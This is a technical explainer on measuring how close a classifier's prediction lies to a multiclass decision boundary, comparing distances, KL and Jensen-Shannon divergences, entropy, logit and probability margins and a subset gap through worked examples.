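# Measuring How Close a Classifier Input Lies to a Multiclass Decision Boundary

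## What a multiclass decision boundary is, and what being near it means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. A multiclass classifier has three or more classes. It divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one per class, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where those regions meet. A small change to an input near the boundary, such as a little sensor noise or a few altered pixels, can change the class it is assigned.

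A classifier with two classes has a single decision boundary, but one with ten classes can have up to 45, one for each pair of neighbouring classes, and these boundaries meet. Measuring how close an input lies to "the" boundary therefore requires specifying which classes matter and what units to use.

### From scores to a predicted class

For each input, a classifier typically computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, negative ones included. Most neural classifiers turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

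p_a = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_a is the logit of class a, p_a is its probability and K is the number of classes. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a small image classifier has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the predicted class is chicken.

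Softmax preserves the order of the classes and gives equal probabilities to classes with equal logits, so the boundary is the same whether it is defined by logits or by probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so chicken's lead of 1.2 over cat makes it about 3.3 times as probable. Dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax changes the probabilities but not their order, so the boundary stays in place. At T = 4 chicken's probability drops from 0.69 to 0.42, and at T = 0.25 it rises to 0.99, even though the image's distance from the boundary is the same.

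A classifier usually predicts the class with the highest probability, but it can use other rules. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, study classifiers that predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If missing a malignant tumour has a higher cost than a false alarm, the region classified as malignant grows, which moves the boundary. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same idea to a robot that must execute, question or refuse an instruction. With Derner's costs, when the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only if the probability of "clear" exceeds 18/19, about 95%. It questions an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear. The standard definitions of the decision boundary, and the measures of closeness based on them, assume that the classifier predicts the class with the highest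 score.

### Where two regions meet

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, place an input on the boundary when more than one entry of the classifier's output attains the maximum. For two particular classes a and b, the condition is:

p_a(x) = p_b(x) = max_k p_k(x)

An input lies on the boundary between classes a and b when the two classes tie and no other class scores higher. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, call the set of these inputs the active boundary of the pair. The boundary of the whole classifier is the union of the active boundaries of all pairs.

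Suppose a classifier has four classes, A, B, C and D, and somebody wants to know how close inputs lie to the boundary between A and B. The chosen classes form a set, S = {A, B}. Four predictions are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong:

| Input | A | B | C | D | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Just inside A, almost on the A/B boundary |
| x2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Exactly on the A/B boundary |
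| x3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Inside C, where A and B happen to tie |
| x4 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Well inside A |

Class A is only about 4% more probable than B at x1, but two and a half times as probable at x4. At x2, A and B tie exactly for the highest probability, even though together they account for only 0.72 of the total.

x3 is the awkward one. A and B tie there too, just as exactly as at x2, but C is seven and a half times as probable as either. Nudge the input so that A edges ahead of B, and the classifier outputs C before and after. This is an inactive tie: two classes have equal scores while a third scores higher, so the tie has no effect on the decision.

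*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) defines the boundary of a pair as every input where the two logits are equal, with no condition on the other classes, so it includes inactive ties. This does little harm in Kiseleva's experiments, which track how rounding a network's weights shifts the boundary between the top two classes at each input. But for a fixed pair such as A and B, the same definition counts x3 as a boundary input.

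With many classes, inactive ties can make up much of the surface where two classes' scores are equal, since any of the other classes may score higher there. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) calls the part of this surface that lies inside the two classes' own regions the effective decision boundary. The paper proves that for a randomly drawn linear classifier with k classes, in high enough dimension, this part is very likely to make up at least one over some polynomial in k of the surface, which may still be a small share.

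*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary without using scores. An input belongs to the boundary of a and b if an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction between them. This definition nearly always gives the same inputs as the definition by ties, but the two can differ where scores touch without crossing. For example, if A's logit exceeds B's by the square of some input coordinate, the two tie where that coordinate is zero, but A wins on both sides. If the tie also goes to A, no small change switches the prediction, so the input is on the boundary only under the definition by ties. Both definitions exclude x3.

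An input whose top classes tie exactly still needs a label. Lei and colleagues draw one at random from the tied classes, while Derner uses a fixed order of caution: ask, then refuse, then execute. Exact ties are unlikely in practice because of floating-point arithmetic, as Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. Anyone searching for boundary inputs therefore has to accept near-ties and needs a way to measure how near they are.

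### The probability triangle and the balance point

Every prediction of a three-class classifier can be drawn as a point on a triangle, because three probabilities that sum to 1 have two free values. Each corner stands for certainty in one class. Each side holds the predictions that give zero probability to the class at the opposite corner, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The triangle is divided into three cells, one around each corner, and every point in a cell has the same predicted class. The borders between the cells are three straight segments, each running from the midpoint of a side to the centre.

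The A/B segment starts at (1/2, 1/2, 0) and ends at the centre. Panahi and colleagues write the points between its ends as (a, a, 1 − 2a), with a between 1/3 and 1/2. Extend the line past the centre toward corner C and A and B go on tying, but a has dropped below 1/3 and C is now on top. That stretch of inactive ties is twice as long as the active segment. (x3 has a fourth class and does not fit on the triangle, but its counterpart would sit far along this stretch, near corner C.)

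Unequal misclassification costs move the segments. In an example from Hartnett and colleagues, missing a case of class 3 costs 10, wrongly predicting class 3 costs 3, and confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1. The segments then meet at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the three expected costs are equal, so the cell of class 3 is larger and the other two are smaller.

Under the plain rule, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is an ordinary point on the boundary between the first two classes. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) gives it and (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) as examples of quite different predictions that both lie on the boundary. The boundary is a single probability vector, (0.5, 0.5), only when there are two classes. With four classes, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the A/B boundary becomes a flat, four-sided patch with corners (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 0,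 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). x2 lies inside this patch.

The corner (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) is the balance point of S = {A, B}. In general, the balance point gives each of the |S| chosen classes a probability of 1/|S| and every other class zero. It is a convenient target because a prediction is easy to compare with one fixed vector, whether by straight-line distance or by a divergence between distributions. To evaluate Mimicry, their tool for generating test images near a boundary, Weißl and colleagues take the balance point as the theoretical boundary and measure the straight-line distance from each prediction to it.

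That distance is 0.06 for x1, 0.29 for x2, 0.94 for x3 and 0.30 for x4. So x2, which is on the boundary, scores almost the same as x4, which is well inside A, and x1 appears far closer to the boundary than either. This is defensible for Mimicry's purpose. The tool looks for images that are ambiguous between two classes and no others, so the 0.28 of probability that C and D receive at x2 (its outside mass) counts as a defect. But the distance depends both on whether A and B tie and on whether they hold all the probability, and only the tie concerns the boundary. Softmax also gives every class a positive probability as long as the logits are finite, so unless S contains every class, the classifier's output can approach the balance point but never reach it.

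### What to settle before measuring

S must be chosen first, and the choice depends on the purpose of the measurement. If every change of prediction matters, the relevant boundary is the nearest one between any two classes, and comparing the two highest scores is enough to detect it. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Potential Surface* that this comparison is fully multiclass, because the whole boundary consists of points where the two highest scores tie. They treat a language model's choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as classification. The 151,936-token vocabulary they cite has about 11.5 billion pairs of classes, and comparing the two highest scores avoids checking every pair.

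Often, though, only some class changes matter. In the tumour example of Hartnett and colleagues, confusing two benign types matters little, but classifying a malignant lobular carcinoma as a benign fibroadenoma is the error to avoid. An alarm based on the nearest boundary of any kind would go off needlessly for an image that lies between two benign types, so S should be limited to the pair that matters.

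S can also contain three or more classes, and then the target is much smaller. Kiseleva counts k − 1 equations for a junction of k classes, since each remaining class must tie with the first. On a two-dimensional slice of the input space, one equation leaves a curve, two leave isolated points, and three generally have no solution. Where four regions do meet, a slight shift in one logit splits the meeting point into two three-way junctions joined by a short edge. A full input space has many more dimensions and so more room for joint ties, but each extra class still removes one dimension. x2 is on the boundary of {A, B} but nowhere near a joint tie of {A, B, C}, because C has only half the probability of A or B.

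The rival class can also change during a search. Weißl and colleagues call a search targeted if it heads for the boundary with a particular other class, and untargeted if it doesn't. A targeted search can be rigid, keeping its target throughout, or dynamic, switching when another class comes closer. Mimicry is dynamic. Given an image of a handwritten 5 whose second most probable class is 6, it heads for the boundary between 5 and 6, but it may change course if 8 overtakes 6 along the way. Switching helps a search get around dead ends, but it can make a measurement misleading, because the number can keep falling smoothly while it changes from measuring closeness to 6 to measuring closeness to 8. Sometimes there is also no single runner-up to follow, as at x3, where A and B share second place.

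Distance to the boundary can be measured in the space of probabilities, logits, features (the activations of an internal layer, usually the last before the logits) or inputs. The choice of space affects how far an input is from the boundary, but not which inputs are on it.

Panahi and colleagues analyse an idealised problem with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. If training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, reaches its optimum, the logit is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary. The probability changes fastest at the boundary and flattens out on either side, so raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 requires moving the input 50% farther from the boundary. The logit is not proportional to distance in general. With a squared-error loss on the same problem, it flattens out too.

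Measuring distance in feature space raises a different problem, because an internal layer can respond strongly to changes that don't affect the final scores. In a small constructed network from the same paper, features move about twice as fast one unit away from the boundary as on it, while the part of that movement that affects the logit falls by more than half. A large movement in feature space may therefore only slightly change the scores that determine the decision.

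Input distance is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "near", and the hardest to compute. Lee and colleagues define it as the distance from an input to the nearest point of the boundary, under a specified norm. When the logits are linear functions of the input, the regions have flat sides, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, and the distance can be computed with simple geometry. Hidden layers allow the boundary to curve, and finding the nearest point then requires a search or an approximation.

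### What a good measure should do

A measure of closeness to the boundary of S should be zero everywhere on the active boundary. Distance to the balance point doesn't meet this requirement, because x2 is on the active boundary and its distance to the balance point isn't zero.

The measure should also be positive everywhere else. The difference between the probabilities of A and B is correctly zero at x2 but wrongly zero at x3, where C leads and the nearest change of decision would be for C to lose that lead. The gap between the top two probabilities is correctly positive at x3, but it is wrongly zero at (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45), where the tie is between C and D and S is {A, B}.

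Irrelevant classes, meaning those outside S that score below every class in S, should also have no effect. The difference between two probabilities does not meet this requirement. If we start from x1 and raise only C's logit, by 2.3, C's probability climbs from 0.04 to 0.29, still below A and B, and the difference between A and B shrinks from 0.020 to 0.015. By that measure the input has moved closer to the A/B boundary, although A's lead over B in logits is unchanged. Leaving C and D out of the calculation would fix this but bring back the error at x3, because C is no longer irrelevant once it scores above A and B. The subset gap, the highest score of any class minus the lowest score within S, avoids both problems when computed on logits.

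## Measuring closeness with divergences between class distributions

A divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Softmax makes every prediction a probability distribution over the classes, so a divergence can compare the prediction, p, with a chosen target. If the target is the balance point, u, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for S = {A, B}, the divergence has the same fault as straight-line distance, since it is not zero at x2, which is on the boundary. We can find the cause of this fault, and a possible repair, in the algebra.

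### Three scores against the balance point

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between p and a second distribution q is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Classes with p_k = 0 contribute nothing to the sum. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise of a person who believes that labels come from q when they are drawn at random from p. The surprise of a label is minus the logarithm of the probability the person gave it.

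The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p‖u) averages over labels drawn from p, so it is infinite whenever p gives any probability to C or D, which have zero probability under u. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main limitations of KL. All four example predictions have some outside mass, so KL(p‖u) is infinite for each. Replacing the zeros in u with a tiny constant makes the divergence finite but not meaningful, because the value depends on the constant. At x1, a constant of one millionth gives 0.56, and one trillionth gives 1.39.

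KL(u‖p) averages ln(u/p) over labels drawn from u, so A and B each have weight ½, and C and D have weight 0. The score is finite as long as p assigns nonzero probability to every chosen class. For two chosen classes, it equals −½ ln(4 p_A p_B).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities in either order. Lin proposed it for that reason, according to Kittler and Zor (2016), in *Delta divergence*. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + u)/2:

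JS(p, u) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(u‖m)

Any class with positive probability under p or u also has positive probability under m, so both terms are finite. The divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 (1 bit in the units Richter and colleagues use). Its square root is a true distance because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL does not.

Weißl and colleagues evaluate Mimicry using Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors.

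| Input | KL(u‖p) | Jensen-Shannon | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| x2 | 0.329 | 0.108 | 0.286 |
| x3 | 1.609 | 0.423 | 0.941 |
| x4 | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.298 |

KL and Jensen-Shannon both place x4 about three times nearer than x2, which is the wrong order. Euclidean distance places x2 slightly nearer, but only because x2's outside mass happens to be split between C and D, and squaring makes one large difference count for more than two small ones. If all 0.28 of that mass were on C, x2 would still be on the boundary, but its Euclidean distance would rise to 0.343, which is greater than x4's. KL(u‖p) and Jensen-Shannon would not change, because they depend only on the total outside mass.

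A theorem from Richter and colleagues helps explain the Jensen-Shannon column. Suppose a stream of labels is equally likely to come from p or from u, and someone has to work out which. They can keep the error rate at or below ε with ln(1/ε)/JS labels, where JS is in natural-log units. For a 5% error rate, 28 labels are enough at x2 and 97 at x4. At x2, p is easier to tell apart from u, a fair coin toss between A and B, because a single C or D label shows that the stream came from p. These label counts are unrelated to whether a small change to the input would alter the decision.

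### Separating outside mass from imbalance

Write p(S) for the total probability of the chosen classes, and r for the prediction restricted to S and rescaled to sum to 1, so that p_k = p(S) r_k for each chosen class. Substituting this into the definition gives:

KL(u‖p) = Σ_{k in S} u_k ln( u_k / (p(S) r_k) ) = −ln p(S) + KL(u‖r)

The factor p(S) comes out of the sum because the entries of u add up to 1 over S. The first term depends only on the probability mass outside S. The second depends only on how evenly the classes in S share the remaining mass, and it is zero when they tie.

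| Input | Outside mass, −ln p(S) | Imbalance, KL(u‖r) | KL(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.0619 | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| x2 | 0.329 | 0 | 0.329 |
| x3 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| x4 | 0.020 | 0.101 | 0.122 |

All of x2's score comes from outside mass. A prediction with no outside mass would have the same score of 0.329 only if A had a probability of about 0.847 and B about 0.153, which makes A about five and a half times as probable as B. Even at x1, nearly all of the score comes from the 0.06 probability on C and D rather than from A's slight lead.

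The imbalance term alone doesn't solve the problem, because it is also zero at x3, where the tie between A and B is inactive. The outside-mass term gives x3 a high score, but it raises x2's score in the same way.

Temperature makes the sum even harder to interpret. At T = 0.5, softmax effectively squares each probability and rescales. x2 becomes roughly (0.43, 0.43, 0.11, 0.03) and its score falls to 0.152, while x4 becomes roughly (0.86, 0.14, 0, 0) and its score rises to 0.372. By this score, x2 is now the nearer of the two, although temperature does not move the boundary. The ranking reverses because a lower temperature shrinks x2's outside mass and widens A's lead at x4.

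### Measuring to the nearest point of the boundary

The balance point is one corner of the A/B boundary, so it is a poor target for a prediction that lies elsewhere on it. The repair is to keep the divergence and let the target move. Among all distributions q on the active boundary, find the one with the smallest KL(p‖q) and take that minimum as the score. (u is also on the boundary, but since KL(p‖u) is infinite it is never the nearest point.)

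Suppose first that a and b are the two most probable classes. The target must satisfy q_a = q_b; call the shared value t. Minimising KL(p‖q) is the same as maximising Σ p_k ln q_k, and the part of this sum that involves t is (p_a + p_b) ln t. Since q has to sum to 1, the best choice is t = (p_a + p_b)/2, with every other class left at its original probability. In other words, the nearest boundary point averages the two leaders and changes nothing else. The other classes then cancel out of the sum, leaving:

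min KL(p‖q) = p_a ln( 2p_a / (p_a + p_b) ) + p_b ln( 2p_b / (p_a + p_b) )

This gives 0.0002 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.093 for x4, which is the right order.

x3 needs more care. Averaging A and B there changes nothing, because they already tie at 0.10, but C is still on top at 0.75 and the result is not on the active boundary. The target must also satisfy the condition that C does not lead. The cheapest way to meet it is to make C equal to A and B, so all three take the average of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75, which is 0.317, and D stays at 0.05. The divergence from x3 to that point is 0.416, the largest of the four.

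The same procedure works for any S. It first averages the probabilities of the classes in S. If any class outside the group is above that average, the procedure adds the highest such class and recalculates the average, repeating until no outside class is above it. The score is the sum of p_k ln(p_k / average) over the final group. For S = {A, B, C}, x2 has a group average of 0.30 and a score of 0.039, so the score distinguishes an input on the A/B boundary from one at the three-way junction.

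Near the boundary, the score is roughly (p_a − p_b)² / (2(p_a + p_b)), so halving the probability margin p_a − p_b quarters the score. This is why the score places x4 more than 400 times as far away as x1, although its margin is only 21 times as large. The square root of the score is roughly proportional to the margin near the boundary.

The repaired score is zero everywhere on the active boundary and positive elsewhere. It still depends on irrelevant classes, because when a and b are the two leading classes, it equals (p_a + p_b) times the divergence between their rescaled probabilities and (½, ½). Raising C's logit by 2.3 at x1, as before, lowers the score from 0.00021 to 0.00016. Dividing the score by p_a + p_b removes this effect as long as a and b remain the top two.

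Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, solved a closely related problem to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its class. They look for the distribution nearest to p with a different top class, whichever class that is. They also put the distributions in the opposite order, and they use the Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable parameter α:

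D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_k p_k (q_k / p_k)^α

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(q‖p), as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes in restating the result.

Their proof starts with a swap. If q ranks two classes in the opposite order from p, exchanging those two entries brings q closer to p. The nearest q therefore keeps p's order as far as it can, and since its top class has to differ, the best it can do is to tie the top two. (An arbitrarily small nudge then breaks the tie in favour of the rival.) The remaining classes keep their proportions to one another. In the KL limit, the tied pair takes the geometric mean of the two original probabilities before everything is rescaled to sum to 1, and the minimum is:

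−ln( 1 − (√p_a − √p_b)² )

This gives 0.0002, 0 and 0.099 for x1, x2 and x4, close to the values from the other order. At x3 it gives 0.360, which is the divergence to the nearest boundary of any kind, where C ties with A or B. Requiring the target to be on the A/B boundary raises this to 0.451.

As α grows without limit, the minimum divergence becomes −ln(1 − (p_a − p_b)), which depends only on the probability margin. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reuses the lemma to protect a model's k highest-ranked entries instead of only the first, and the nearest vector then has a run of equal values around the k-th place.

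### Entropy measures closeness to the centre

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, is a common measure of how uncertain a prediction is, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of closeness to a boundary. If U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, then:

KL(p‖U) = Σ_k p_k ln(K p_k) = ln K − H(p)

The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = ln K − KL(p‖U), where U is the uniform distribution over the K classes. High entropy therefore means that p is close to U, the centre of the probability triangle or of its higher-dimensional counterpart. All K classes tie at the centre, which is only one point of the decision boundary.

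Consider two predictions over seven classes. The first gives 0.5 to each of two classes and 0 to the others, so it is exactly on a boundary. The second gives 0.4 to one class and 0.1 to each of the other six, so the top class is four times as probable as any other. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.75, so the second is far more uncertain in the sense that its label is harder to guess. But the divergence to the nearest boundary point is 0 for the first and 0.096 for the second, about the same as for x4.

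Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, ran into this problem when choosing which unlabelled images a person should label next. In their ten-class illustration, a prediction nearly tied between two classes has an entropy of 1.34, while one with a clear leader has a higher entropy, 1.69, because the small probabilities of many other classes add to it. They argue that this distortion gets worse as the number of classes grows, and rank images by the gap between the two highest probabilities instead.

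This problem does not arise with two classes. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) notes that picking the inputs with the highest entropy, the smallest margin or the lowest top probability is then equivalent. A two-class prediction has only one free number, and all three criteria select the input whose class probabilities are closest to 0.5. Intuitions from the two-class case are a poor guide when there are more classes. In the running example, entropy is 1.27 at x2, 0.92 at x1, 0.83 at x3 and 0.70 at x4, so x1, which is almost on the A/B boundary, scores only slightly higher than x3, which is deep inside C.

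Sometimes the uniform distribution over all classes, U, is the intended target. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains a classifier to recognise its own classes and adds a penalty, KL(U‖p), on inputs that belong to none of them. The paper treats a uniform prediction as zero confidence, which is the appropriate output for such inputs. With this target, S contains every class, so the outside mass is zero and only the imbalance term remains.

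### When to count outside mass

For a smaller S, whether probability mass outside S should count depends on the score's purpose. It should count for a tool like Mimicry, which looks for images that are ambiguous between two classes and no others. By that standard, x1 is an excellent result and x2 is a mediocre one, and a low KL(u‖p) correctly identifies x1.

A low score also helps rule out inactive ties. If KL(u‖p) is below ln 1.5, about 0.405, then A and B together have more than two thirds of the probability. At least one of them has more than a third, while C and D share less than a third, so the top class must be A or B. A score close to zero means the prediction is close to the boundary, but a high score doesn't mean it is far away.

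Counting outside mass is misleading when the question is whether a small change can switch the decision from A to B, especially with many classes. Suppose A and B tie at 0.30 each and a hundred other classes have 0.004 each. Each of the others is 75 times less probable than A or B, yet together they raise KL(u‖p) to 0.51, more than four times x4's score. Reporting −ln p(S) and the imbalance term separately shows how much of the score comes from outside mass, though inactive ties still need a separate check.

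### Gradients near zero probability

A score that ranks predictions well can still work poorly as a search objective. Many searches follow the score's gradient with respect to the logits, which depends strongly on the choice of divergence when some probabilities are close to zero.

For KL(u‖p), the derivative with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − u_k. If B is a chosen class with almost no probability, the derivative is about −0.5, a strong signal to raise B's logit. The slope of ln p_B grows as p_B approaches zero, but softmax makes p_B less responsive to its logit, and the two effects cancel. For KL(p‖u), with a target u that has no zeros, the derivative is p_k(ln(p_k/u_k) − KL(p‖u)). As p_k approaches zero, it shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the signal to raise B's logit fades when the prediction is very lopsided.

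*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) uses both orders of the KL divergence. A generator learns to produce unfamiliar images that the classifier is confident about, and the classifier learns to be uncertain about them. The generator's objective contains KL(p‖U), while the classifier trains on KL(U‖p) because that order gives stronger gradients towards the uniform prediction. For example, if one of ten classes has a probability of 0.9991 and the other nine have 0.0001 each, the derivative with respect to the first class's logit is 0.899 under KL(U‖p), more than 100 times the 0.0083 under KL(p‖U).

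*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces KL with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It argues partly that total variation pulls all the class probabilities evenly towards uniform. The pull is even on the probabilities, but softmax makes it uneven on the logits. In the same ten-class example, the derivative with respect to the leading class's logit is only 0.0009.

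The gradients of the Jensen-Shannon and Euclidean scores also shrink when the prediction is confident. At (0.001, 0.001, 0.997, 0.001), deep inside C's region, the derivative with respect to A's logit is −0.499 under KL(u‖p), −0.003 under Jensen-Shannon and −0.001 under Euclidean distance. A gradient-based search that starts from a confident prediction will therefore barely move under Jensen-Shannon or Euclidean distance.

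KL(u‖p) has the opposite weakness close to the boundary. At x2 its derivatives are −0.14 for A and B, 0.18 for C and 0.10 for D, so a search that has already reached the A/B boundary keeps moving to reduce the probabilities of C and D. The divergence to the nearest boundary point, KL(p‖q), has zero gradient at x2, as it should, but its gradient is small far from the boundary. With two classes at 0.999 and 0.001, its derivative for the weaker class is −0.007. The reversed version in the KL limit of Li and colleagues' formula has a derivative of −0.499 there and is still zero on the boundary, so it is the better search objective of the two.

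### Comparing predictions at two nearby inputs

Divergences can also compare the prediction at an input with the prediction at a slightly altered copy. The result measures how sensitive the classifier is to that particular alteration, and it can be large for an input far from any boundary and tiny for an input on one.

Suppose a little noise changes x1's prediction from (0.48, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02) to (0.46, 0.48, 0.04, 0.02). The predicted class switches from A to B, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.0009. Now suppose noise changes x4's prediction from (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01). The divergence is 0.175, about 200 times as large, although the predicted class is still A and the input has moved deeper into A's region.

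Classes that don't affect the decision can distort the comparison further. If x1's copy has the same probabilities for A and B but C rises from 0.04 to 0.059 and D falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the divergence is 0.044, about 50 times what it was when the class switched. Kittler and Zor call this effect clutter. They study disagreement between two classifiers applied to the same object, but the arithmetic is the same. They sampled a million pairs of random predictions and found that KL could take almost any value even when both predictions had the same probability for the dominant class. The effect was worse with six classes than with three.

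Their alternative, Delta divergence, merges every class except the two predicted ones into a single "neither" category and takes the total variation distance. If both predictions have the same top class, the result is the difference between the two probabilities they give that class. Merging removes the clutter, so the change in C and D at x1 scores zero. But the switch from A to B at x1 scores only 0.02, while the harmless change at x4 scores 0.20. Delta divergence is a cleaner measure of how much the prediction changed, but we still have to compare a change with the distance to the boundary to tell whether it matters for the decision.

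Li and colleagues add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classify many noisy copies, and let p be the share of copies assigned to each class, which is not the same as the softmax output. For two images a distance L apart, the Rényi divergence of order α between their two sets of shares is at most αL²/(2σ²) for any network. If this bound is less than the smallest divergence from p to a distribution with a different top class, the two images must have the same most frequent class. They also use stability training, which trains the network to give similar softmax outputs for an image and its noisy copy. This is meant to keep predictions steady under noise, so that the leading class receives a larger share of the noisy copies and p lies farther from the boundary. They do not claim that stability training alone makes a classifier robust to deliberate attacks.

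## Measuring closeness with margins between class scores

A margin is the difference between two class scores. Unlike a divergence, it compares only the two highest-scoring classes, so it is zero at x2 even though the classifier assigns some probability to other classes there.

### Probability margin and logit margin

Let a be the most probable class and b the runner-up. The probability margin is p_a − p_b, and the logit margin is z_a − z_b. Write Z for the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by, so that ln p_a = z_a − ln Z. Subtracting the same expression for b gives:

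ln p_a − ln p_b = (z_a − ln Z) − (z_b − ln Z) = z_a − z_b

Z cancels, and the other classes enter only through Z. In the probability margin Z remains. If m is the logit margin:

p_a − p_b = (exp(z_a) − exp(z_b)) / Z = p_a (1 − exp(−m))

The bracketed factor, 1 − exp(−m), depends only on the scores of classes a and b, but p_a falls whenever another class's score rises. At x4, p_a is 0.70 and exp(−m) is 0.4, so the probability margin is 0.70 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42.

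*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies the same cancellation outside neural classifiers, to programs that score candidate diseases for a patient with a suspected rare disease. Some patients' scores are higher across the whole list, which raises the top score but leaves the difference between the top two unchanged. The paper notes that only measurement, not this algebra, can show whether the margin is a good sign of confidence.

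Subtracting one class score from another cancels what they have in common, which may also be informative. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studies models that score an image against written prompts, and splits the top two logits into their difference, which is the margin, and their average. The average reflects how strongly the image matches the prompts at all. An image that matches two prompts well can have the same margin as one that matches both badly. This is correct when measuring closeness to the boundary, but it makes the margin a poor detector of unfamiliar images.

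The highest probability alone does not measure closeness. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares the predictions (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher top probability but is nearer to a change of class, because its probability margin is 0.21, while the second's is 0.32.

The logit margin m limits the top probability p_a, because no other class can score above the runner-up. With K classes, p_a lies between 1/(1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)) and 1/(1 + exp(−m)). For x4's margin, these bounds are 0.45 and 0.71 with four classes, and 0.0025 and 0.71 with a thousand. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses this constraint to choose a separate temperature for each input. When the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, p_a is close to its upper limit, so ranking inputs by p_a gives almost the same order as ranking them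 by the logit margin.

### Distance to the nearest tie

The probability margin also has a geometric meaning. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, finds the nearest tie to a prediction by straight-line distance. To make a and b tie, move both to a shared value t and leave every other class alone. The squared distance is (p_a − t)² + (p_b − t)², which is smallest when t is the average of p_a and p_b. Each of the two then moves by half the margin, so the distance is:

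√( 2 × ((p_a − p_b)/2)² ) = (p_a − p_b) / √2

The new point is still a probability vector, because replacing two entries with their average doesn't change their sum. It also lies on the active boundary, because the average is at least p_b and no third class is above p_b. A tie between a and any other class would require closing a larger difference. The probability margin divided by √2 is therefore the distance to the nearest boundary of any kind.

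The nearest point is the one that minimised KL(p‖q) in the previous section. The distances are 0.014 for x1, 0 for x2, 0.460 for x3 and 0.297 for x4. Compared with the distance to the balance point, x4's value hardly changes, while x2's drops from 0.286 to 0. The same calculation works on logits, where the distance is m/√2. Both distances are between predictions, so neither measures how far the input itself has to move.

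### The subset gap

For a chosen set S, the subset gap takes the place of the top-two margin:

G = max_k z_k − min_{a in S} z_a

The gap G, the highest score overall minus the lowest score in S, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all classes in S tie for the top score. If G is zero, the lowest score in S equals the overall maximum, so every other score in S must equal it too. Conversely, if all of S ties for the top, its lowest score is the maximum and G is zero. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for both logits and probabilities. At (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45), where the top-two margin is zero, the gap for S = {A, B} is 0.40 in probabilities and 2.197 in logits.

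G is the sum of the spread within S and the shortfall. The spread is the highest score in S minus the lowest. The shortfall is the amount by which the highest score outside S exceeds the highest score in S, or zero if it doesn't.

| Input | Gap in probabilities | Gap in logits | Spread (logits) | Shortfall (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.65 | 2.015 | 0 | 2.015 |
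| x4 | 0.42 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0 |

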